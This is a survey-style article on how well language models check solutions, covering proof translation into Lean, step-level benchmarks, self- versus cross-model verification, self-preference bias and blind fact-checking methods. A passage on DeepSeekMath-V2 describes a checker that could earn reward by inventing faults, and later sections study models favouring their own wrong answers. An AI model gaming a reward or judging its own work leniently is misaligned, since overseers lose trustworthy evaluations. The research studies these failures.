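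The strictest checkers are proof assistants such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every inference in it follows fixed logical rules. Most solutions are in ordinary language, so a language model has to translate them first. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a translation can drop a condition or reverse an implication, in which case Lean verifies a different statement. A translation can also combine several steps into one. Suppose a solution derives b from a and then c from b, but the translation states only that a implies c. If Lean finds its own proof of that, an error in either of the original steps stays hidden.

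Their system, also called FaithSieve, splits a proof into small moves, and a language model rates how suspicious each one is. The system translates the earliest suspicious move and a few before it, then scores how faithful each translation is:

faithfulness = √(premises kept × conclusion kept) × overall match

All three quantities run from 0 to 1. A translation that kept half the premises and the whole conclusion, with an overall match of 0.9, would score 0.64. Lean's result counts only if the translation scores high enough.

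The researchers tested FaithSieve on 350 olympiad-style problems with labels that experts had confirmed. It identified the exact first faulty step, or correctly passed a sound proof, in 81.4% of cases, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4, the model it runs on, judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level problems, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. Lean's checks are dependable, but a language model still chooses what to test and judges whether the translation into Lean is faithful, so its errors can affect the result.

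### Early tests against marked errors

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, tested whether a checker learns more from labels on steps or on whole solutions. The researchers drew between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and trained checkers on the same solutions, changing only the labels. A larger process reward model supplied the step labels because using people would have been too expensive. Checkers trained on step labels did better at every amount of data.

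The same experiment showed a weakness of answer keys, which can't be used to identify solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Checkers trained on the larger model's verdicts on whole solutions did noticeably better than checkers trained on a comparison with the answer key.

*ProcessBench* (2024) measured how common such answers are, using 3,400 solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Among solutions with a right final answer, a wrong step appeared in 3.5% of those to school problems (GSM8K) and 18.8% of those to competition problems (MATH). For two sets of olympiad-level problems, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the shares were 32.2% and 51.8%. A wrong step matters if other people will reuse the method or if the task is to prove something, though it may not matter to someone who needs only the number.

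In the test, the checker has to name the first wrong step or state that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, which stays close to the lower of the two. A checker that was right on 95% of correct solutions and 33% of faulty ones would score 49, compared with 64 under an ordinary average, and one that approved everything would score zero. According to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), process reward models at the time did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and general models prompted to critique each step often did better.

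Researchers still use ProcessBench and have not settled whether a good checker needs step labels. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a checker wrote out its reasoning and received a reward only for correctly predicting whether the whole solution was right. Its judgment of individual steps also improved, because checking steps carefully helps it make that prediction. In the comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), however, the best ProcessBench result came from a model trained on many step labels, and a model trained on automatically generated labels scored very low. The models in that comparison scored steps without writing out their reasoning, which may explain some of the difference.

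### Tests on harder proofs

By 2025, solvers could handle much harder problems than those in ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues collected 80 recent problems from ten mathematics olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. Human annotators spent more than 500 hours grading the steps in 200 of the solutions. A step passed only if it was both correct and properly justified, and the annotators rejected 780 of the 1,860 steps.

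Many of the 29 checkers did far worse on this test than on ProcessBench. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score for finding the first faulty step fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 58.0 to 2.5. The weakest checkers approved nearly every step. GPT-5 did best at finding the first faulty step, with 69.7. It scored 89.5 when it only had to judge whether the whole solution was correct, so it often recognized a faulty solution without finding the first error.

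Changing the checker's instructions made a large difference. When GPT-5 labeled every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected, its score for finding the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points, while Seed-OSS-36B lost almost twelve. Pandit and colleagues suggest that labeling every step forces closer inspection, which helps only models capable of it. Longer reasoning also helped, raising gpt-oss-120B's step-labeling score from 61.5 at low effort to 74.6 at high effort. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

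The study also offers some evidence that checking is easier than solving, since models labeled a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly. But this is a low bar, because a checker that approves every step is right about exactly the steps the solver got right, and so matches the solver's score without finding any errors.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended such tests to undergraduate and doctoral mathematics, using 888 proofs that models wrote and experts assessed. The experts read each proof to the end, because the first error may be a harmless slip in notation while a later one invalidates the argument. Kong and colleagues also tested whether the checker's reasons agreed with the experts' findings. The table gives results for five of the eleven checkers they tested.

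| Checker | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected with sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 61.3% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

The first two columns are the true and false acceptance rates. At these rates, if a solver is right 60% of the time, 81.6% of the answers GPT-5.5 accepts would be correct, compared with 70.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 is stricter and would accept only 58 answers in 100, compared with 83 for Claude Opus 4.8. The rates are for difficult cases, because Kong and colleagues left out proofs that were easy to judge. The models date from before August 2026, and newer ones may do better.

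On 31 problems that appeared in both parts of the benchmark, models that wrote better proofs rejected more of the flawed proofs they checked (rank correlation 0.78), but they tended to accept fewer of the correct ones. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 proofs, 94 of them because it treated a customary shortcut or a harmless choice of notation as an error. It also accepted 112 flawed proofs, of which about two thirds contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap, and most of the rest were incomplete or referred to the wrong earlier step.

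### Errors of omission

A checker can find a contradiction by comparing two statements in the text, but to find an omission it has to work out what is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often each is found in explanations of moral judgments about images and short texts. They started from explanations without known errors, then removed a necessary premise or step, added a contradiction, or inserted an invented detail. Six models found 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the inventions, but only 30–68% of the omissions. People showed the same pattern, noticing 69% of contradictions and 39% of omissions.

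When the models checked the same explanations five times, they found every contradiction each time but never found 58% of the omissions. Better instructions helped more than repeating the check. The checker found 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given a list of possible error types, with false alarms on 20% of the sound explanations in both cases. Telling it to look specifically for omissions raised detection to 90% but also raised false alarms to 50%.

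Moral judgments leave more room than mathematics for disagreement about what an explanation needs to include, and some readers may have thought a missing premise too obvious to mention. But checkers also miss omissions in proofs. In one solution that Pandit and colleagues examined, Claude Sonnet 4 left out a case in an argument by cases, and Seed-OSS-36B approved the step.

Step scores can miss omissions, because a missing step gets no score. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) therefore adds a completeness score for each medical problem in a doctor's note. In one example, the plan for a patient with neck strain left out an MRI scan and got a completeness score of only 0.11.

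### A clinical test with unclear results

In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI*, Jullien, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a checker on clinical reasoning. The solver decides whether a statement follows from a short clinical text, contradicts it, or does neither. The checker then examines the facts the solver used and the form of its reasoning.

In questions about causal attribution, the statement is that a treatment caused an effect, and the solver should look for a comparison group. Questions about compositional grounding depend on how several details fit together. One question describes giving fludarabine to an elderly patient with leukemia. The drug suits the disease, but the daily dose is almost five times the standard one, and the course lasts 14 days instead of five.

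In their discussion, Jullien and colleagues put the checker's accuracy at 98–100% on causal attribution and 20–60% on compositional grounding, but their results table gives 60–98% and 16–49% for the four models in normal operation.

Even the lower figures may be a poor measure of checking. The table covers four models and four types of question, and in all 16 combinations the checker's accuracy is identical to the solver's before revision. A checker that approved every answer would produce the same result. This checker must have rejected some answers, because the system revised some, but the two accuracies can match only if it rejected as many right answers as wrong ones. The study also used only 20 questions of each type, all written from templates, so it is weak evidence that the checker could tell good reasoning from bad.

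### Checking whether the faults are real

A checker can reject a flawed proof for an error that isn't there. The verdict still counts as correct, but a solver that acts on the criticism may change a sound step and leave the real error in place. The last two columns of the table show how often something like this happens. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but its reasons agreed well enough with the experts' findings in only 55.1%.

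*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a way to train a checker to invent fewer faults. The checker lists the problems it finds in a proof, then gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. According to published notes on the paper, experts had graded the training proofs on the same scale. A checker rewarded only for matching the experts' scores could earn the reward even if the faults it listed were invented. DeepSeek therefore added a step called meta-verification, which tests whether the listed faults are real. DeepSeek reports that this substantially reduced the number of invented faults.

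Kong and colleagues trained one checker with a reward for the right verdict and another with a reward that also depended on its reasons. On 94 proofs kept out of training, the first checker rejected 67.3% of the flawed proofs and the second rejected 72.1%. Both accepted about 66% of the correct proofs.

False alarms are hard to count unless the steps are labeled right or wrong. If a perfect step checker examined 100 solutions with correct final answers, drawn from a set like Omni-MATH, it would reject about 52 of them for containing a wrong step. A test that used only the answer key would count all those rejections as false alarms, and would give a perfect score to a careless checker that approved all 100 solutions. To tell the two checkers apart, a test has to count rejections of fully correct solutions separately from rejections of solutions with a correct answer but a wrong step.

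This takes expert time, so the most demanding tests are small. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 proofs of research-level problems, 13 flawed and 3 correct. Referees described 24 errors in the flawed proofs in enough detail to compare with a checker's reasons. Three correct proofs are far too few to estimate how often a checker raises false alarms.

Running the same checker several times and accepting a proof only if every run approves it can catch more real errors. When Kong and colleagues used eight runs of their best trained checker this way, the share of flawed proofs it accepted fell from 23.0% to 15.0%, while the share of correct proofs it accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. The ratio of true to false acceptances, which determines how much a checker improves accuracy, rose from 3.5 to 5.3. Requiring unanimity helps only when at least one run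 detects the error, so it would do little for omissions like those that all five runs missed in the study by Park and colleagues.

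## Experiments that pair many solvers with many checkers

A checker's acceptance rates depend partly on which model wrote the answers, so researchers learn more by having many models solve the same problems and many models judge the solutions. Two large studies from 2025 did this. Lu and colleagues examined how much the relationship between solver and checker matters. *Variation in Verification*, by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, examined the effects of problem difficulty and the strength of both models.

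In both studies the checker evaluates a finished solution and sends nothing back to the solver. The results therefore show how well the checker judges solutions, but not whether a solver would make good use of the criticism or whether the solver's reply could lead the checker to drop a valid objection.

### Thirty-seven models in both roles

Lu and colleagues studied 37 models that anyone can download, with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. Sixteen are base models, and developers trained the other 21 further to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. Lu and colleagues sort the models into seven families, but every model began as either a Llama or a Qwen. This includes the four in the DeepSeek family, which are Qwen models that the company DeepSeek trained on text from its R1 model. A DeepSeek model that checks a Qwen2.5 model counts as a cross-family checker, although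 the two share most of their early training.

The researchers used a program to generate three of the nine problem sets: small 3SAT logic puzzles, in which the solver must set variables to true or false to satisfy every condition; Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells; and products of two 4 × 4 matrices. Two more sets are mathematics problems, from GSM8K at school level and from AIME, an American competition that supplied 963 problems. The other four depend more on knowledge. CommonsenseQA covers everyday facts, GPQA covers advanced science, and two parts of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, cover science and technology and the social sciences. Each checker judged whole solutions and was told to evaluate them as a teacher would a student's answer.

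The main measure, verifier gain, needs only one round of verdicts. Lu and colleagues compared it with the improvement from actual resampling in all 144 pairings of 12 models, the three smallest from each of the four further-trained families. The two correlated well, but the largest of the 12 models has 14 billion weights, so the test leaves out the biggest models in the study.

### The order of the gains

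On average, self-checking produced the smallest gains, same-family checking slightly larger ones and cross-family checking the largest. Lu and colleagues show the gains in charts without listing the values, so only their order can be reported here. The differences were clearest among strong models. Models that solved more problems also accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models gained more.

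*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports a similar split. It measures the chance that a model's self-check rates a right answer above a wrong one, which would be 0.5 for a coin toss. On school science questions, this chance rose from about 0.77 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights to about 0.89 for one with 7 billion. A DeepSeek-R1 model of similar size did not judge its own answers well.

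Lu and colleagues' ranking depends partly on which models do the solving. Qwen3-32B is one of the strongest models in the study, so when it checks other families instead of itself, most of the solvers are weaker and leave more errors to remove. For a strong model, cross-family checking would therefore rank above self-checking even if family made no difference.

### Solutions that resemble the checker's own

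Comparing the models' solutions gives better evidence that the relationship between solver and checker matters. For the same 12 models, Lu and colleagues used a separate program to turn each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, then calculated how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were. This gave 24 same-family pairs and 108 cross-family pairs. As similarity rose, false acceptances rose in both groups, and verifier gain fell in cross-family pairs. The gains in same-family pairs were too small to show a clear trend.

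A second measure was the probability that the checker's weights assign to the solver's text. Most checkers assign a higher probability to Llama 3's short, conventional solutions than to DeepSeek's long ones, which often backtrack. To correct for such differences in predictability, Lu and colleagues subtracted each solver's average across all checkers. This also largely removes the problem of solver strength, because it compares different checkers of the same solver.

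The false acceptance rate still rose with similarity, with a slope of 0.459 across families and 0.238 within them. The slope for verifier gain was −0.183 across families and near zero (0.043) within them. Similarity therefore seems useful for choosing between checkers from other families, but not between those from the solver's own family. A designer can calculate either measure without an answer key. But the checkers also differed in size and training, so the slopes do not prove that similarity itself causes the false acceptances.

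### How further training changes a checker

Lu and colleagues compared the base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with versions that had received further training. The further-trained models were better solvers, by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. But when they checked their own answers, they accepted more wrong ones and gained less from checking than the base versions did. Qwen3's gains from same-family checking also fell. Both families became better at checking answers from other families, especially Qwen3.

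The improvement in cross-family checking is easier to interpret than the decline in self-checking. A cross-family checker evaluates mostly the same solvers before and after its training, so the change reflects the checker's own ability. In self-checking, the solver improves too, so there are fewer errors to find, and those that remain may be harder to detect.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the newer models gain little from checking themselves because they already do so while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait," "let me check" and "that's wrong," and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a solver has already corrected the errors it can recognize, the same model will find few more in a separate check.

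This can only be part of the explanation. A phrase like "wait" does not show that the model found anything, and Qwen2.5 became worse at checking itself after further training even though it almost never writes such phrases. *Beyond Solving*, the version of the paper listed for the machine learning conference ICLR, attributes the change to further training in general rather than to training in reasoning. That explanation fits the Qwen2.5 result better.

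### Mathematics, logic and factual recall

The type of task also made a large difference. On AIME, GSM8K, 3SAT and Sudoku, checkers were more accurate relative to the solvers than on the other five sets. Gains were also larger on these four sets, whether a model checked its own answers, those of a model in the same family or those of a model from another family.

Lu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of work a check requires. Even in their small 3SAT puzzles, where eight true-or-false variables have only 256 combinations, testing one combination takes less work than searching through them. Matrix multiplication requires no factual knowledge, yet it fell into the group with smaller gains, and the obvious way to check a matrix product is to calculate it again. The gains therefore depend on whether an answer can be checked with less work than it takes to find it.

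Checking a factual answer, such as the date of a treaty, is usually no easier than producing it. This limits how much pairing a solver with a checker can improve factual accuracy when both models work from memory.

The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the knowledge sets are multiple-choice and the mathematics problems require a numerical answer. Exam writers choose wrong options that seem plausible, while a slip in arithmetic can produce an answer that is obviously too large. The study does not separate the effect of the kind of knowledge tested from the effect of the question format.

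### Difficult problems and strong solvers

Zhou and colleagues used 14 open models, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, and one closed model, GPT-4o. Each model made 64 attempts at each of 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 901 language-based reasoning problems. The researchers measured how easy each problem was by the average share of correct attempts. The checkers then judged eight of each solver's attempts at each problem, half of them correct where possible.

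On easier problems, checkers accepted more of the correct answers, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no consistent trend. The reason seems to be that many checkers solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The two bags end up the same if Bob picks either of the two balls that now match in color, so the chance is 2 in 6, or 1/3. The solver correctly answered 1/3, but GPT-4o, as the checker, miscalculated the chance as 1/5 and rejected the answer.

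Zhou and colleagues used another model to search GPT-4o's checks for such mistakes. Among the hard problems, it found one in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o had rejected a correct answer.

When there are few options, a checker that works this way can do worse than a coin toss. If a question has three options and the checker always picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct answer and accepts about half of the wrong answers, because they match its own. Its average accuracy on correct and wrong answers would be about 25%. Zhou and colleagues did find accuracies below 50% on the hardest language-based problems.

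The solver's strength mainly affected what share of its errors the checkers caught. As a checker, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Similarity between the two Qwen models may contribute to that difference, but nearly all the checkers caught a smaller share of the errors from stronger solvers.

Weak solvers contradict themselves, make arithmetic mistakes or give no final answer more often than strong ones. On a question about whether two randomly chosen primes have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and concluded that the sum is always even. A stronger solver is more likely to miss a case early on and reason consistently from there, which leaves no contradiction for the checker to find.

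Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that many of the errors strong models accept in their own answers would also get past an unrelated checker. This complicates the account of Lu and colleagues, who found that strong models accept more of their own errors and take this as a sign of bias.

### When a stronger checker helps

Models that solve more problems are generally better checkers, but how much better depends on how hard the problems are. Zhou and colleagues found that checking accuracy rose steadily with solving ability on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, it rose at first and then leveled off at about 65%. On the easiest problems, models that could solve nearly everything still differed considerably in how well they checked.

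As a checker, GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and with strong solvers. In those cases, both checkers added little, with gains of roughly ten points at best. A smaller checker can therefore replace a larger one mainly where checking brings little benefit.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models were often less accurate at checking solutions than at solving the same tasks. They accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and often missed small errors in nearly correct solutions. They checked more accurately when given explicit criteria.

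### How a checker narrows the gap between two solvers

In one of their most striking results, Zhou and colleagues found that adding a checker narrowed the accuracy gap between two models from Google's Gemma 2 family. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, the model with 27 billion weights was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the one with 9 billion. When GPT-4o checked both models' answers and the researchers counted only those it accepted, the gap fell to 2.5 points, a reduction of 75.7%.

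An invented example shows why this happens. One solver is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, and the checker accepts 90% of each solver's correct answers.

| | Weaker solver | Stronger solver | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a checker | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Checker accepts 30% of errors from both | 81.8% | 92.3% | 10.5 points |
| Checker accepts 30% of the weaker solver's errors and 60% of the stronger solver's | 81.8% | 85.7% | 3.9 points |

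The gap nearly halves even when the checker is equally good at catching both solvers' errors, because the weaker solver has more errors to remove. It shrinks much further when the stronger solver's errors are harder to catch. The weaker solver is still less useful, since the checker accepts fewer of its answers. In the last row, it accepts 66 in 100 from the weaker solver and 84 in 100 from the stronger one.

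The 75.7% figure also comes from a favorable case. When Zhou and colleagues used all the problems in each subject, the gap between a weaker and a stronger solver mostly shrank by 30–50%.

Pairing a weaker solver with a strong checker can still save money. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B was right 93.8% of the time alone and 95.4% with GPT-4o as its checker, while GPT-4o alone reached 95.2%. The pair used 193 tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-4o per problem, compared with 482 when GPT-4o solved the problems itself. This suits an operator who can run the small solver cheaply and pays for each use of the larger model.

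### Self-preference or missing knowledge

There are two main explanations for why a model accepts its own errors. One is self-preference, a tendency to favor text because the model produced it. In experiments with news summaries, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models that were better at recognizing their own text also favored it more (*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, 2024). The rival explanation is that a model that lacks the knowledge to answer correctly also lacks the knowledge to notice the error. In that case, it should be just as likely to accept the same error from another model.

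Simple measurements cannot separate these explanations. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model may rate its own answers higher because they are better. It addresses this by comparing the model's ratings with reference judgments of quality.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a more direct control. They measured how likely a model was to choose its own answer over a better one. They then replaced its answer with an equally poor one from another model, measured again, and counted only the difference as self-preference. When they repeated the experiments of four earlier studies this way, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

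Some of the preference remained. On a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers a 37.6% chance of winning, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. The difference was 9.2 points for the version with 14 billion weights and 11.9 points for the one with 32 billion. The three smallest versions showed no self-preference. The rise with size fits Lu and colleagues' finding that stronger models accept more of their own errors, although choosing between two answers is a different task from accepting or rejecting one.

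*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily checkers accept wrong answers to questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each checker was and for how easily each solver's errors were accepted in general. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a checker that accepted 60% of other models' errors would accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

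A model without any self-preference could also produce this result, even though it looks like strong evidence of one. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the question again, it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. A checker that misreads an image in the same way twice will agree with its earlier answer whether or not it recognizes the wording. To separate self-preference from repeated error, researchers would need to show the checker the same wrong answer in another model's words.

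In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), models judged answers to questions about a text and could see the reference answer. With that access, Llama 3.1 8B showed little self-preference, as the missing-knowledge explanation predicts.

Some failures fit neither explanation well. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) describes a self-check on a problem in which Sara earns money for mowing a lawn, but only after the first four times. The checker copied that condition word for word but did not apply it, and approved a solution that counted earnings from every mowing.

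Jin and colleagues also found that a better procedure could help without adding any knowledge. In their method, the model identifies a visible difference between the accepted answer and an alternative, then looks for that detail in the image without seeing either answer. With the same model used throughout, this method reduced false acceptances by 14.6 percentage points more than the best method that only hid the original answer.

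The evidence suggests that missing knowledge and repeated misreadings account for much of the apparent self-preference, though some larger models also have a smaller true preference. Hiding the author's name is therefore unlikely to solve the problem. A checker needs different knowledge, outside evidence or a procedure that makes it look at something the solver overlooked.

### Tests on newer and larger models

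Most of the models in the two large studies date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones are far stronger. Some of the test problems have also become too easy. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* reports that when one of three mid-sized solvers made four attempts at each GSM8K problem, a vote among the attempts was right 96.9% of the time. At least one of the four was right 99.0% of the time, so even a perfect checker choosing among them could add only 2.1 points.

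Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of their study with Qwen3-235B and with two Qwen3 models that reason at length. Errors by strong solvers were still harder to catch. One difference was that the reasoning models rejected more wrong answers on easier problems.

Studies from 2026 cover stronger models but fewer pairs. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had Qwen3-235B make 12 attempts at each problem and compared three ways of choosing among them. In the first, a single model scored the attempts. The second took the most common answer among them. In the third, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem separately, and their most common answer was used to choose among the attempts.

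| Problems | Scores from a single model | Most common of the 12 answers | Most common answer among four models | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 62.2% | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA | 26.3% | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.9% | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The four models did best on all three sets, and the single model's scores did worse than a simple vote on two of them. But the four models solved the problems themselves instead of judging the attempts, so their advantage comes partly from this difference in method. The contrast between mathematics and knowledge was less clear than in Lu and colleagues' study. The four models achieved about half of the possible improvement over the simple vote on both OlympiadBench and MMLU-Pro, but only about an eighth on GPQA.

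*TCS-BENCH* (2026) tested models on 300 research-level proofs in theoretical computer science. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted one of its own proofs, its verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so counting them rarely helped identify a doubtful proof. But criticism from other models ranked a correct proof above a wrong one about 85–90% of the time.

A comparison using recent commercial models gives less support to cross-family checking. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Reviews were scored on both the share of errors found and the share of reported errors that were real. GPT-5.4 did not score significantly higher than Claude reviewing in a new session, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude.

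The reviewers found partly different errors. One review by Claude and one by another model found 56.7% of the planted errors between them, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from the mixture. Song also excluded one set of Claude's reviews because its origin was uncertain. Because the errors were planted, the experiment could not test whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes, where a checker from another model family should help most.

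## Trials that measure factual accuracy with and without a checker

Researchers often have the checker examine factual claims one at a time, because a biography or a summary of medical research can contain dozens of them. If the checker gave a single verdict on the whole text, it would have to either reject many correct claims because of one wrong date or let the wrong date through. Researchers then measure either the share of claims that are true or the share of texts that contain no error.

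### From a text to a list of questions

Suppose a solver writes this invented sentence: "The Aldwick Bridge, which Mary Holt designed, opened in 1931 and replaced a ferry." It contains three atomic claims: Holt designed the bridge, it opened in 1931, and it replaced a ferry. A language model usually splits the sentence, and it has to make each claim understandable alone, so "opened in 1931" becomes "the Aldwick Bridge opened in 1931."

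The system then turns each claim into a question, such as "In what year did the Aldwick Bridge open?", and the checker answers it. If the checker answers 1934, which conflicts with the claim, the system marks the claim as doubtful. Finally, the solver or another agent revises the text. It can change the date, call it uncertain, or delete the claim.

The checker can rely on its memory, documents supplied with the task, or a search. Checking from memory often helps little, as Lu and colleagues found for factual recall. Checking against documents shows only whether the text matches them, and a search can return pages that are wrong or describe a different subject with the same name.

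Rewriting a claim can also hide an error before the checker looks for it. *ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a claim that mentions "a 2017 American black comedy crime film." An agent told to identify the film replaced this description with the title, *War Dogs*. The film came out in 2016, so the replacement removed the incorrect year that made the claim false. This kind of check also cannot find facts that the text leaves out, because its questions all come from the text.

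### Why the checker should not see the draft

A language model continues the text it receives. If that text includes a draft saying that a bridge opened in 1931, the model is likely to give 1931 when later asked for the opening date. The checker may therefore confirm the draft without recalling or looking up anything. A blind check withholds the draft, but the question must also leave out the date, because asking "Did the bridge open in 1931?" encourages the checker to agree.

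In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues had Llama 65B write short biographies from memory, plan questions to check its own claims, answer them and write a new version. According to an automatic grader with access to Wikipedia, 55.9% of the claims in the original biographies were true. The share rose to 60.8% when the model answered its questions with the draft in view, and to 63.7% when it answered each one separately without the draft. It reached 71.4% when the model also compared each answer with the draft in a separate step before rewriting.

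The 2.9-point difference between 60.8% and 63.7% is some evidence that blinding helps. But the blind version also kept the answers separate, so that an error in one could not influence the next, and the experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from hiding the draft. The explicit comparison added 7.7 points, more than the separate answers did. A checker's correct date doesn't help if nobody notices that it contradicts the text.

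Blinding the checker to the draft keeps it from copying the answer but doesn't give it knowledge it lacks. A model that has learned a false date will repeat it even without seeing the draft, and the matching answers will seem to confirm the date. Jin and colleagues' models similarly repeated their errors about medical images.

### Cross-examination and shared biographies

In *LM vs LM* (2023), Cohen, Hamri and colleagues had an examiner model question a solver model about a claim the solver had made and look for contradictions in its answers. If the solver has dated the Aldwick Bridge to 1931, the examiner might ask when the bridge celebrated its fiftieth anniversary. An answer of 1984 would imply that the bridge opened in 1934, so the examiner could detect the inconsistency without knowing the right date.

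Across several sets of questions, this method found more than 70% of the false claims, and more than 80% of the claims it flagged were false. It works when the solver is guessing, because guesses tend to vary across follow-up questions. But a solver that has learned a wrong date can answer them all consistently and pass. The trial measured only how well the examiner detected errors, not how accurate a text would be after revision.

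*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024, first released in 2023) measured the accuracy of revised texts. Several copies of ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, each wrote a bullet-point biography from memory, read the other copies' versions and revised their own. This is closer to mutual checking than to debate, the paper's term for it, because no copy had a side to defend. Most of the paper's tests used three copies and two rounds. A language model compared the biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists with reference versions. The score was 66.0% for one copy working alone, 68.3% for one that reviewed its own draft, and 73.8% for the group.

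These checkers all saw the drafts but had no outside evidence. In one exchange, one copy wrote that the computer scientist Tomas Lozano-Perez was born in Spain, and another wrote that he was born in Cuba. The first changed its answer to Cuba, and both attributed their final answers to "further research," though neither had done any. Du and colleagues note that the answer the copies agree on may be wrong. In another example, a copy wrongly credited David S. Johnson with the 2013 Turing Award. After reading a draft that mentioned the Knuth Prize, it added that prize but kept the false claim about the Turing Award.

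### MARCH: a blind check used in training

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCH*, used a blind check to train a model instead of correcting its finished answers. Three agents take part, all of them the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with different instructions:

1. The solver receives a question and a set of documents, and writes an answer based only on the documents.
2. The proposer receives the answer and writes a question for every important number in it.
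3. The checker receives these questions and the documents, but not the solver's answer. For each question it cites its evidence and gives a number, or states that it cannot answer.

A program then compares the numbers. The reward is 0 if they all match and −1 if any differ. The checker answers each question several times, and only its most common answer counts. Training adjusts the model's weights to make texts with a reward of 0 more likely. It applies the same reward to the solver's and the checker's answers, so the model practices both roles. It needs no answer key or human labels.

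Comparing only numbers is simple, because nobody has to decide whether two phrases mean the same thing, but it leaves much of a text unchecked. In one of Li and colleagues' published examples, the solver describes a form of parkinsonism found on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. It states that 52–59% of patients have hallucinations and links the disease to eating soursop, a tropical fruit. The proposer asks about the percentages but not about the link to soursop.

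The example also shows that a question can reveal part of the draft, even though the checker never sees the draft itself. The proposer asks for the lower and upper ends of the range for hallucinations, which leads the checker to look for a range. The evidence it cites gives 52% for patients with one form of the disease and 59% for patients with another. Both numbers match the draft, so the claim passes, although they are figures for two separate groups and not a range for all patients.

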